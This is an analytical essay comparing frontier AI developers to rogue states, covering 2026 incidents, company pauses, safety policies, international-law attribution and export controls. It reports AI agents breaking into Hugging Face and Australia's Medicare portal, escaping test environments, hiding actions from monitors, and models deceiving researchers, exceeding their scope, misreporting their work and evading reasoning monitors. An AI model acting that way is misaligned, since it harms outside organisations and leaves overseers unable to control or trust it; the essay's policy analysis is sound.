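A developer may be willing to obey a government but unable to do so. Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any AI model fully resistant to attempts to bypass its safeguards. If Lutnick had ordered the company to guarantee that nobody could misuse Fable, it could have obeyed only by keeping the model switched off.

The break-ins by OpenAI's agents raise the same problem. The break-ins were already illegal, and OpenAI did not want its agents in Australia's Medicare portal. The company did not learn of that breach until weeks later. A stricter order to its managers would have achieved little unless it also required something they were able to do.

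Blunt orders are easier to carry out. A company can stop a training run, or cut its models off from the internet during training, as OpenAI said in October that it would. These measures take time and money, so developers hesitate to adopt them unprompted, and a legal duty could help. Similarly, regulators cannot guarantee that a chemical plant will never leak, but they can require better valves and close the plant if its owner does not install them.

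A government can have a model switched off as long as it runs on computers the developer controls. Once the developer publishes the model's weights, or a thief copies them, neither the company nor its government can switch off every copy. Leicht points out that the kind of filter that satisfied officials in June wouldn't protect such a model, because users can train the safeguards out of it. The claim that governments have lost control is therefore largely true of published models, but it would be true even if every developer obeyed every order.

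### Countries without a frontier developer

Singh and Reuel acknowledge that their study concentrates on great powers. Most governments have no frontier developer under their own law, and the Fable order showed how little say they had. Earlier that month, the EU had negotiated access to Mythos 5 for its cybersecurity agency. Euronews (2026) describes European and other allies as unprepared when access disappeared. In *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, Bertuzzi (2026) quotes a European Commission spokesman as saying that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners".

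Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said, "Nobody has done anything wrong in the situation", but added that countries would be doing wrong if they accepted it and did not diversify (Fortune, 2026). In France and the Netherlands, politicians who agree on little else responded to the order by calling for Europe to have its own AI. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) lists among them the centrist Gabriel Attal, Jordan Bardella of the French far right and the Dutch nationalist Geert Wilders. On 16 June the French prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, announced that his government would adopt a model based on technology from the French developer Mistral. He said France could not rely only on its partners' goodwill, according to the Korean journalist 김 in *앤트로픽 ‘미토스’ 사용제한, 美 동맹들에 AI 경각심 불러*. More than 100 senior cybersecurity experts, including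 Americans, signed an open letter asking Washington to lift the restrictions.

The G7 leaders met that week at Évian in France, with the heads of the main AI companies as guests. President Macron sought a way around the ban that would let "trusted partners" keep their access, Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports. These partners could be countries or companies, according to The National (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met one-to-one with many of the heads of state, who told him they wanted AI companies as dependable partners. He told them, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine," according to Axios' *New global order* (2026).

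Amodei, who was also at Évian, could not have given Macron what he wanted without Lutnick's permission. Another government had used the company to cut France off, although meetings like these make it easy to think of AI companies as states.

Building an alternative will be slow. Semafor's *White House’s Anthropic block set to dominate G7* puts Mistral's likely valuation at about $23 billion, roughly a fortieth of Anthropic's. A national model might also have to run on foreign computers. Three American companies control 85% of Canada's cloud computing, according to a Canadian study that Prospect cites. A government could download a Chinese model and run it on its own machines, where no foreign official could switch it off. The government would still depend on China for the next version.

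Some allies have more leverage over the supply of chips. The German Marshall Fund names Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, whose firms provide essential parts of the industry, including the machines that print circuits onto chips. Withholding them would threaten the entire American AI industry and cut the allies' firms off from some of their best customers, which is out of proportion to a dispute over one company's conduct.

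A government has more leverage over developers if its market is large. The European Union can fine a developer a share of its worldwide sales, and few companies would give up all their European customers to avoid a rule. Australia, with about 27 million people, has less leverage. In February 2021 Facebook blocked news in Australia for about a week in protest at a bill that would make it pay publishers. It restored the service after the government agreed to amend the bill. The law passed and Facebook signed deals with some publishers, so the government had some power, but it had to bargain with a company that could do without the Australian market.

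After the Medicare breach, Australia could summon OpenAI's executives, punish offences under its own law or ban the company's products. OpenAI sent Kwon to answer questions in parliament. But OpenAI develops its models abroad, and banning ChatGPT in Australia would not stop an agent in an American data centre from trying to breach another Australian website. The US Congress could pass a law requiring OpenAI to keep such agents off the internet, while Australia would have to persuade the company to do so or the US government to require it.

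## Whether AI developers behave as rogue states are said to

Officials in Washington called states rogue mainly because of their conduct, so the comparison needs its fourth premise, that AI developers defy accepted rules. That conduct consisted of hostile intent, breaches of accepted rules, concealment, and indifference to threats that would restrain other governments.

Hostile intent is the easiest comparison to judge. Nothing public by December 2026 suggests that anyone in charge at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google wanted their models to attack outsiders. Iraq's rulers chose to invade Kuwait, whereas OpenAI needed several days to work out that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The evidence about rules, concealment and threats is more mixed.

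### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary plan that required stricter safeguards as its models became more dangerous. For instance, a model that could help people make biological weapons would need better protection against misuse and theft. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research centre GovAI, explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its progress got ahead of its safety procedures. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

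Anthropic rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026 and dropped the pledge. Anthropic (2026) said that its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not argue strongly that the risk was low, but those results did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic also said that the federal government had shown little interest in safety rules. It doubted that a company could meet the strictest requirements alone, and cited a RAND report that calls security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

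Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) retains a narrower promise. It covers "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace the company's whole research staff or double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic is about to have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. It will also delay if every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are weaker. In other cases, it promises only to "strongly consider" a pause. Since the leading companies are only a few months apart, Anthropic may never have a lead that would require it to delay.

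The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the policy change as a matter of trust, because Anthropic abandoned a commitment not to proceed when that would be dangerous. People who had relied on that commitment have a fair complaint. But the change is a poor match for North Korea's refusal of nuclear inspectors. North Korea had a treaty obligation to other states, whereas no law required Anthropic's pledge, its board could amend the policy, and the company published the new version with its reasons. The episode is better evidence about voluntary promises in general, since Anthropic withdrew this one because it expected the promise to become hard to keep, before that had happened.

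### Warnings and competition

Leaders of AI companies also keep building technology they say is dangerous. Leah Siskind of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, asks in *When It Comes to AI, Why Is 'Out of Control' the Goal?* (The National Interest, 2026) why these leaders warn of human extinction while "pressing down on the gas".

AI developers usually say they keep going because they are caught in a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes it. In this dilemma, two developers would both be safer if both slowed down, but one that continues can take customers from a rival that slows down, and one that slows down falls behind a rival that continues. Each therefore does better by continuing, whatever its rival does, and both end up worse off than if they had both slowed down. Anthropic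 adds that when a careful company pauses alone, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

This explains how people with no hostile intent could race. The argument is also convenient, because any competitor can use it without proving that it would handle a lead more responsibly than the others. Governments of all kinds have reasoned this way in arms races, so racing does little to distinguish rogue states from others.

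A developer that sincerely believes it is caught in such a dilemma should want someone to bind all the competitors at once. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development (Willison, 2026). The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Nolan (2026) reports that there were more than 1,200 of them and that they wanted the tools in case a slowdown ever became necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement as companies, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

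The endorsements are evidence against the charge that these companies reject outside control. But they required little of the companies, because the request was for the means to slow down later, and supporting it did not oblige anyone to slow down in the meantime.

### The pauses of 2026

Both companies stopped some work in 2026, to their own disadvantage. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer, and the company restarted that run on 28 August. Between the two-week pause and that date, OpenAI trained models on a smaller scale under stricter controls. Some other research and work on customer products also continued, according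 to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which it estimates uses about a fifth as much computing power as the model activity it covers. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false. OpenAI told the White House of its plan to delay Astra without being required to, an official said in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

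Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. In April the company had decided not to release Mythos to the public. Around the same time, it began moving staff, including about 150 product engineers, to security, reliability and privacy work, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic says it hit the brakes on AI testing following autonomous hacks*.

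In September OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models, after a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* dates the restart to 1 October. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents test its defences, and some escaped through previously unknown software flaws, which the company then fixed. Earlier in the year, a pilot review by two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations it had repaired everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not checked the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

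OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Citing The Wall Street Journal, Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests. OpenAI described the problem more mildly, saying the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Cancelling a new flagship model while competing with Anthropic is hard to reconcile with indifference to danger.

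The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation became public. According to OpenAI's safety report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 partly because of a similar fault.

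These pauses show that developers respond to evidence of danger, at least once an incident has become public or a test has gone badly. They are weaker evidence of what a developer would do if a rival were pulling ahead. OpenAI and Anthropic chose what to stop and when to start again, and no outside body could have made them wait longer.

### What developers publish

The late disclosures of 2026 support the charge of concealment, but the same companies also publish a good deal that embarrasses them. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor, in some tests, at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. The model also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes good test results less reassuring. Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks "did not warn us" how badly its models might behave. Under its current policy, it promises regular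 risk reports, and outside reviewers may publish their disagreements with them.

Unlike a government hiding a weapons programme, AI developers publish safety findings about their own models. But California and the European Union now require some safety reporting by law, so not all of this disclosure is a sign of goodwill. Developers also choose most of the tests and write up the results themselves, and they cannot report behaviour they failed to notice.

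### Negligence and hostile intent

The agents that attacked Hugging Face broke in because of how people had trained and tested them. An essay in Breakthrough Journal that is sceptical of AI doom explains how this happened. In training, a model receives a reward for reaching a goal, even if it cheats and nobody notices, so training makes it more likely to cheat and to hide it. OpenAI then gave such agents impossible tasks and almost unlimited computing power, in a poorly secured test environment with its commercial safeguards switched off.

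Siskind, who worries more about the companies, reads the facts similarly. People turned down the safety limits, designed the test environment, and gave the agents a tool that let them reach the internet. She calls each of these a human decision, "reviewable and preventable". That describes negligence, which in law means a failure to take reasonable care.

Responsibility can also be spread across several organisations. In the three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July, its models reached the internet because of a mistake in another company's test environment, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Days later, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately given the model internet access. If unintended harm made an organisation rogue, the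 institute, a government safety body, could also be called rogue.

Intent matters to policy because it affects what will change someone's behaviour. A hostile actor wants the harm and will look for a way around each new obstacle. A negligent company wants to save time or money, so a government can change its behaviour with penalties that outweigh those savings. American officials built rogue-state doctrine for regimes they thought might not be deterred by such penalties. AI developers respond to pressure. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 within hours of receiving Lutnick's letter, and it used the courts when it resisted Hegseth.

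Penalties must be large enough to work, however. California's maximum fine of $1 million is about what OpenAI was spending every two days in October searching its own records. No board would ignore a European fine of 3% of turnover, which would be $1.2 billion for a company with sales of $40 billion. Investors can also punish a careless company, especially one that needs their money, as OpenAI did in November when it was raising funds at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. But investors also reward speed, and OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra a few days before Anthropic was due to go public.

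Liability works least well for the worst disasters because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Its owners would lose their whole investment whether the damage was $2 trillion or $10 trillion. This is a reason for governments to require precautions in advance, even from well-intentioned developers.

Negligence stops being the right word if the harm keeps recurring, because knowingly running an unjustified risk is recklessness, which the law generally treats more severely. OpenAI's staff had noticed models reaching the open internet by late May, and the company still ran the July test. Each further escape makes it harder for any developer to say it could not have foreseen the next one, even if nobody there wanted it to happen.

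### The charge of exaggeration

Some critics think developers exaggerate the danger for their own benefit. Hussain (2026), in *Who's afraid of 'rogue AI'?*, relays a New York Post investigation in which industry insiders claimed that OpenAI and Anthropic had exaggerated their incidents to win rules that would keep out competitors. Hussain finds the timing suspicious because Hugging Face, OpenAI and Anthropic made their announcements within two weeks of one another. Abhi Kumar, co-founder of the company Voice AI, thought the Hugging Face case looked more like a badly secured test than a machine waking up.

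The motive is plausible, since a large company can absorb the cost of safety rules more easily than a start-up or an open-source project. Breakthrough Journal mentions another suspicion, that companies want to slow down because the race is costing them so much. But the evidence for a planned campaign is weak. Hugging Face announced the first attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI also waited weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, which would be odd if it were trying to publicise rogue AI. Those who play down the danger also have interests. Jensen Huang, who dismissed "doomsday narratives" as theatrics, runs Nvidia, which would lose chip sales in a slowdown.

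Outside tests are a better guide to what models can do than anyone's motives. AISI found that recent models can take over a well-secured simulated network, so the ability is real even if companies gain by talking about it. Kumar's point about poor security is compatible with this, because a weak model could not have exploited the mistakes.

Breakthrough Journal's case is stronger because it accepts that the technology is powerful and disputes only what the incidents prove. The article, whose writers disclaim any special expertise in AI, argues that every prominent incident involved models in training or testing, in settings meant to probe their limits. It compares the incidents to test flights, in which engineers push a prototype to extremes to learn how it fails. It finds no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment, meaning behaviour contrary to what people intend, in commercial models with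 reasonable safeguards. It also argues that the idea of misalignment is incoherent, because people apply it both to a model that obeys a request for a bioweapon and to one that disobeys an instruction not to cheat. The article contends that the debate neglects the more obvious danger of what people will do with these tools.

This is a good reason not to use tests with the safeguards off to predict how commercial products will behave. It also weakens the comparison with a rogue state, because testing a prototype is not an act of aggression. But a test pilot flies where a crash will hurt nobody else, whereas these agents got into the systems of organisations that had not agreed to take part. The agent in the Medicare case was also not taking a hacking test.

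### Who gains from the label

Calling a company a threat to the state can also serve the interests of the accuser. The supply chain risk designation let the Department of War punish a supplier that had refused its terms. It helped Anthropic's rivals too. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that the two companies were said to be negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. Nearly a thousand of their employees signed a letter urging them to resist the same military pressure.

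The timing of the designation suggests that such a label can be only loosely connected to danger. Hegseth announced it over a contract term, before any of the year's known break-ins by AI agents.

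## Who answers when a developer's AI breaks into another country's systems

International law places most of its duties on states. If a government's hackers break into another government's computers, the victim can hold the attacking state responsible. But no government is known to have told OpenAI's agent to enter Australia's Medicare statistics portal in June 2026. Alpert writes in *US v China* that the breach raised for the first time the prospect of hostile actions by AI "without a political decision behind them".

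OpenAI has no such duties to Australia. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* explains that international law does not bind companies. The United Nations' principles on business and human rights only guide them. Any international claim would have to be against the United States, the company's home state. Australia would need to show either that the agent's act counted as an act of the United States, or that the United States had failed in its own duty to prevent it.

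### When a private act counts as a state's

The rules on attribution, meaning whose acts count as a state's, are in the International Law Commission's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*. The commission is a UN body of legal experts. Its articles are not a treaty, but courts treat most of them as a statement of customary law, which binds states because they generally follow it as law. A private person's or company's act can become a state's act in four main ways:

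- **State organs (Article 4).** The person belongs to the army, the police, a ministry or another part of the government. The state answers for its organs even when they exceed their orders.
- **Delegated authority (Article 5).** The law gives a private body some governmental power, as when a security firm runs a prison.
- **Instruction or control (Article 8).** The person acts on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control.
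- **Later adoption (Article 11).** The state acknowledges the act and adopts it as its own. Iran did this after students seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, when Ayatollah Khomeini endorsed the occupation and kept it going.

A state's control over an armed group is hard to prove. In the 1980s the United States financed, trained and equipped the contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua. But in 1986 the International Court of Justice held that the United States was not responsible for the contras' crimes, because Nicaragua had not proved that it had "effective control" of the operations in which the crimes were committed.

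The Medicare breach does not come close to any of these. OpenAI is a private company. According to Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations*, it was one of eight firms with which the Pentagon announced agreements in May 2026 to put AI on classified systems, but selling software to a military is not an exercise of governmental power. The agent was working for OpenAI, and nothing public suggests that American officials instructed it or endorsed what it did.

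The answer would change if a government agency had been running the same agent. Just Security mentions reports from June that Anthropic was helping the National Security Agency, an American intelligence service, to use Mythos for offensive hacking. If an agent run by that agency broke into an Australian portal, the break-in would legally be an act of the United States, even if the agent had exceeded its instructions.

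### The duty not to let territory be used

A state can also be responsible for failing to act. Under international law, a state has a duty of due diligence not to knowingly let its territory be used to harm other states' rights. The leading case is the International Court of Justice's *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949). In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. The court never established who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships.

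The judges inferred from circumstantial evidence that Albania knew about the mines. Albania kept a close watch on the strait, so nobody could have laid them without its government finding out. The court held that controlling a territory does not by itself prove that a government knows what happens there. But a foreign victim usually cannot investigate there, so the judges allowed Britain to rely on indirect proof.

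In an older case, a privately owned smelter at Trail, British Columbia, sent sulphur fumes across the border that damaged farms in Washington State. An arbitral tribunal held in 1941 that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury of this kind in another state, and that Canada was responsible for the smelter's conduct. Canada had already agreed by treaty to pay for earlier damage, which made the tribunal's work much easier.

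The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) applies the duty to hacking. Independent lawyers wrote it at the invitation of NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia, so it is expert opinion, not law. In their view, a state must take feasible measures against cyber operations from its territory that affect another state's rights and have serious adverse consequences. The duty applies only if the state knew or should have known about the operation. Most of the experts did not think a state had to monitor its networks or prevent attacks in general.

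Governments disagree about whether even this limited duty is binding. In 2015 a group of government experts at the United Nations agreed on a voluntary norm that states "should not knowingly allow" such use of their territory. France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan consider due diligence a legal obligation in cyberspace. The United States said in 2021 that it had not found enough state practice to support a general obligation. Australia has written that a state aware of a wrongful operation on its territory "should" take reasonable steps to end it, without describing this as a binding duty.

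The disagreement is mostly about how old rules extend to new technology. Supporters of a binding duty argue that the court stated the Corfu principle in general terms, so states would need an agreement to exempt cyberspace from it. Opponents want evidence that states accept the duty for hacking specifically. The supporters have the better case when a government knows of an attack in progress and could easily stop it. Their case for a duty to monitor is weaker, because Albania was already watching the strait and the court did not need to decide whether it was obliged to.

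### What Washington knew about the Medicare breach

Lawyers commenting publicly on the breach have mostly discussed Australian criminal law. No government appears to have set out how the international rules apply. Suppose that due diligence is binding and that the agent ran on computers in the United States.

The breach might still be too small to trigger the duty. The Tallinn experts applied it to private hacking only where the same act by the state would have been unlawful. Lawfare describes a continuing dispute over whether any unauthorised access to another state's systems violates its sovereignty, or only access above some threshold. The United States holds that international law does not prohibit every cyber operation conducted without the other state's consent, according to *The White House Authorized Private Hack-Back*, a PostQuantum essay by a security practitioner. Edison's *Australia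 Plans New Law to Hold AI Companies Liable* reports that the agent retrieved credentials and source code and wrote files to the system. That is more than reading a web page, but Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor, which makes "serious adverse consequences" hard to prove.

A bigger obstacle is what US officials knew. The United States was in breach on 18 June only if they knew, or had good reason to know, that OpenAI's agents were about to break into foreign systems, and knew early enough to act. OpenAI staff had seen warning signs by late May, but a company's knowledge does not count as its government's, and nothing public shows that OpenAI had told officials by then.

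US officials knew that frontier models could hack. The Commerce Department had restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 six days before the breach, which would help Australia show that Washington had a general warning and the power to intervene. That would probably not be enough, because Fable was another company's model and the concern was about what its users might do with it. In Albania's case, the court inferred that the government knew about a particular minefield in a strait it was watching.

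*Autonomous AI and unauthorised access*, a note by the Australian law firm Sparke Helmore, says that OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. After that, the US government could no longer say that such attacks were unforeseeable. But the Medicare agent had finished a month earlier, so the US could then only warn Australia. If OpenAI had told an American official about the breach in August, and the official had kept quiet until September, Australia could have compared this with Albania's silence about the minefield. No evidence has emerged that this happened.

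Australia would have a stronger claim against the United States over a later breach. TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports that the Medicare intrusion was one of at least four into Australian government websites. By 25 September, American officials knew about it and about agents probing their own agencies' sites. If a similar agent broke into an Australian hospital the following spring, the US government would have to explain what it had done since then. A voluntary accord with the companies would be a weak answer, because the same government had once made a developer withdraw a product in an evening.

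Basing responsibility on knowledge gives governments a reason not to monitor their developers, because they have less to answer for if they know less. When President Trump revoked the rule requiring developers to report large training runs, he also reduced what a foreign government could later prove the US government knew. Federal staff who test models are part of the state, so what they learn counts as the government's knowledge. Lawyers can limit the incentive not to monitor by asking what a government should have known, but only if they also accept that governments have some duty to look.

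### What Australia could lawfully do

If the United States were in breach, Australia could demand that it end the violation, promise not to repeat it and repair the harm. Australia could also take countermeasures, such as suspending a treaty obligation to the United States. These steps would normally be unlawful, but a wronged state may use them to make the responsible state comply, as long as they are proportionate and do not involve force. Australia could expect little help from international bodies, because the United States has a veto in the Security Council and withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction during the Nicaragua case.

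Unless the United States has breached international law, Australia has no right to take countermeasures against it, but it can still take unfriendly steps that are lawful. TimesLIVE reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had partnerships in planned Australian data centres that were awaiting government clearance when the news broke. Officials could consider the break-in when deciding whether to grant clearance.

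Sending Australian hackers into OpenAI's servers to collect evidence would be much riskier. After the explosions of 1946, the Royal Navy swept the Corfu strait for mines without Albania's consent, partly to find out who was to blame. The court held that the sweep violated Albania's sovereignty, even though it also held Albania responsible for the explosions. Software that hacks back automatically would be worse. Haataja warns in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*, a paper for the Australian Army, that such software would have to make complex legal and factual assessments, and that its errors could escalate a conflict.

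Australian courts offer a more direct route. A company is easier to pursue there than a rogue state, because foreign states generally have immunity for their official acts and OpenAI has none. Toby Walsh, chief scientist at the University of New South Wales' AI Institute, said Australia "ought to be prosecuting the company", according to Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*.

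The lawyer Blaine Hattie told Information Age that prosecuting OpenAI would be difficult. The relevant offence is unauthorised access to restricted data. Software has no legal personality and so cannot intend or know anything, so a prosecutor would have to prove that OpenAI had the intention or knowledge, even though the agent did something its operator had not foreseen. Australian law lets prosecutors prove a company's intention by showing that its corporate culture tolerated offences. But they must normally also show that an employee, agent or officer committed the act, and it is doubtful that an AI agent is an "agent" in that sense.

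Edison reports that Australia's government is considering a new offence of failing to prevent harm, under which prosecutors would need to show that a developer had not taken reasonable precautions. The government has also accepted a rapid review's call for mandatory incident reporting and a regulator that can impose penalties, according to *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* in the Czech magazine Computertrends. The bill is due in 2027, and the new offence would almost certainly not apply to conduct in June 2026.

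Sanctions are the option closest to rogue-state policy. In January 2024 Australia used its cyber sanctions for the first time, imposing a travel ban and financial restrictions on Aleksandr Ermakov, a Russian hacker, over the theft of data from the health insurer Medibank, according to Insurance Journal (2024). Imposing sanctions on OpenAI's managers would treat people who had failed to control a research tool like a man accused of stealing millions of patients' records. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, instead complained to OpenAI's chief executive and argued for international safeguards in his speech at the United Nations, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*.

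### Harbouring states, privateers and chartered companies

If OpenAI's conduct is not an American act, the better historical comparison may be with private groups that states have sheltered, hired or chartered.

The Taliban government of Afghanistan sheltered al-Qaeda, which planned the attacks of 11 September 2001, and refused to hand over the group's leaders. The United States went to war with both. Some governments have since defended a broader doctrine, under which the victim of an armed attack may use force against a group in another country if the government there is "unwilling or unable" to stop it. Australia relied on this argument in 2015 when it joined air strikes on Islamic State in Syria. Mexico, Brazil and other states have objected to the doctrine. Critics say that the UN Charter contains no such exception, and that strong states will decide which weak states are "unable".

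Even the doctrine's supporters would not apply it to the Medicare breach, which fell far short of an armed attack. The comparison is still useful because it distinguishes the group that causes the harm from the government that could stop it. The Fable order showed that the United States can restrain its developers, so the dispute would be about whether it is willing. The comparison is misleading about the group itself, because al-Qaeda wanted to attack, whereas OpenAI reported its own agent's breach.

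Privateers were private ships that a government licensed, through letters of marque, to attack enemy trade. They gave a state extra naval power at little cost, but they also seized neutral ships, and courts spent decades on the resulting claims. The main European powers abolished privateering in 1856. PostQuantum suggests that governments may have found privateers more expensive to police than they were worth.

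In August 2026 President Trump revived something like privateering when he signed *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a White House memorandum that lets vetted American companies, under federal control, hack foreign criminal groups. An official from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security must both review each operation and approve it in writing. They may not approve an operation that is likely to kill or seriously injure anyone, or to amount to a use of force. The government can require a company to post a bond of at least $1 million, much as privateers once had to post bonds.

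Officials stress federal control to answer the charge of vigilantism. A PostQuantum article points out that this brings them very close to the wording of Article 8, which makes the companies' operations acts of the United States. Under the memorandum, a company that hits an American's computer by mistake must stop and report it, but the article finds no comparable provision for notifying or compensating a foreign bystander. An Aspen Digital article against reviving letters of marque also warns that other countries will claim the same licence.

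Just Security notes that the memorandum does not exclude AI agents. If a developer's agent were used in this programme and strayed into a foreign hospital's network, that country would have a far stronger claim against Washington than Australia has over Medicare. The privateer comparison therefore fits a developer that hacks for the government, but not OpenAI's research agent, which had no commission from anyone.

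English monarchs gave the East India Company a monopoly and, in time, the right to make war and peace in Asia. From the mid-eighteenth century, it conquered and ruled large parts of India. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on AI and international law, says that in the early nineteenth century the company controlled half of global trade and had its own army. The essay argues that today's technology giants lack the company's economic and military power but rival its role because their cultural and political influence is arguably greater.

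Atal, Taggart and colleagues (2025), in *Oligarchic sovereignty*, draw a sharper distinction between colonial companies and today's technology billionaires. The companies maintained their own armies and governed territory, and European and Asian states treated them as sovereign. The billionaires instead try to use the state's power, through donations, contracts and influence over officials. Atal and colleagues also describe pressure from governments, which draw technology firms into national security projects.

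The East India Company is a good model of how a home state can profit from a private power and then have to take charge of it. Parliament began to supervise the company's government of India in 1773, set up a board to control its political affairs in 1784, and transferred its territories to the Crown in 1858, after a rebellion. But the company exercised governmental authority that the Crown had granted, so under the modern Article 5 Britain would have had to answer for the company's wars. OpenAI has no such grant, so a foreign government has less recourse against the United States than the comparison suggests.

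### Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty

States have solved this problem for space activities by agreeing to answer for their companies. Under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, a state is internationally responsible for its national activities in space, whether a government agency or a private firm conducts them. Private activities also require "authorization and continuing supervision" by the appropriate state. The article was a compromise between the Soviet Union, which wanted only governments to operate in space, and the United States, which wanted to allow private companies as well.

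The United States meets this duty partly by licensing launches, and it requires launch companies to carry insurance for damage to others. A separate 1972 convention makes the launching state pay for damage its space objects cause on the ground, even without proof of fault. After a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid Canada 3 million Canadian dollars.

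*Silicon Sovereigns* discusses a book by Verity Harding, a former Google DeepMind policy chief, who presents the space treaty as a model of political leadership over a new technology. The essay calls this a curious choice, since private interests now drive space exploration and Elon Musk dominates the American programme. On the narrower question of responsibility, however, that history supports Harding's choice, because the United States still has to answer for what a private company does, even though that company now does much of what NASA used to do.

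Under a similar rule for AI, Australia would have to show that the Medicare agent belonged to an American company and that the intrusion violated Australia's rights, but not what American officials knew about the agent. The US government would have had to authorise OpenAI's work with internet-connected agents beforehand and keep supervising it, so officials' ignorance would be evidence that the government had failed to supervise. States would still disagree about whether minor intrusions violate sovereignty, unless the new rule settled the question.

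Supervising AI would be harder than supervising rockets, because launches are rare and visible, whereas OpenAI had to search its own records to find out what its agents had done. Regulators could not approve each run, but they could license types of work, such as training agents with access to the internet, and inspect the company's monitoring. States would also have to decide who is responsible when a developer from one country rents a data centre in another to serve a customer in a third. Compensation rules would need a new definition of damage, because the 1972 convention covers death, injury and harm to property, and most of Australia's known loss from the Medicare breach was the time spent investigating it.

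## What the comparison implies for export controls

Export controls are the rogue-state policy that the US government has applied most to AI. They already exist, whereas a treaty making states answer for their AI companies would take years to negotiate. They also look easier to apply to AI developers than most rogue-state policies, because they work by denying inputs and developers depend on advanced chips from a handful of suppliers.

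### How American export law works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs export controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It keeps a list of sensitive goods, software and technology. Whether a seller needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. For each kind of application, BIS presumes approval, decides case by case or presumes denial, which is close to a ban.

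The rules also apply outside the United States, covering "reexports" from one foreign country to another and many foreign products made with American technology. This matters for AI because factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's advanced chips. BIS also keeps the Entity List, a blacklist of foreign companies, institutes and individuals. Sellers need a licence to send a listed company items that other companies in the same country may be able to buy without one. The Chinese company Huawei has been on the list since 2019.

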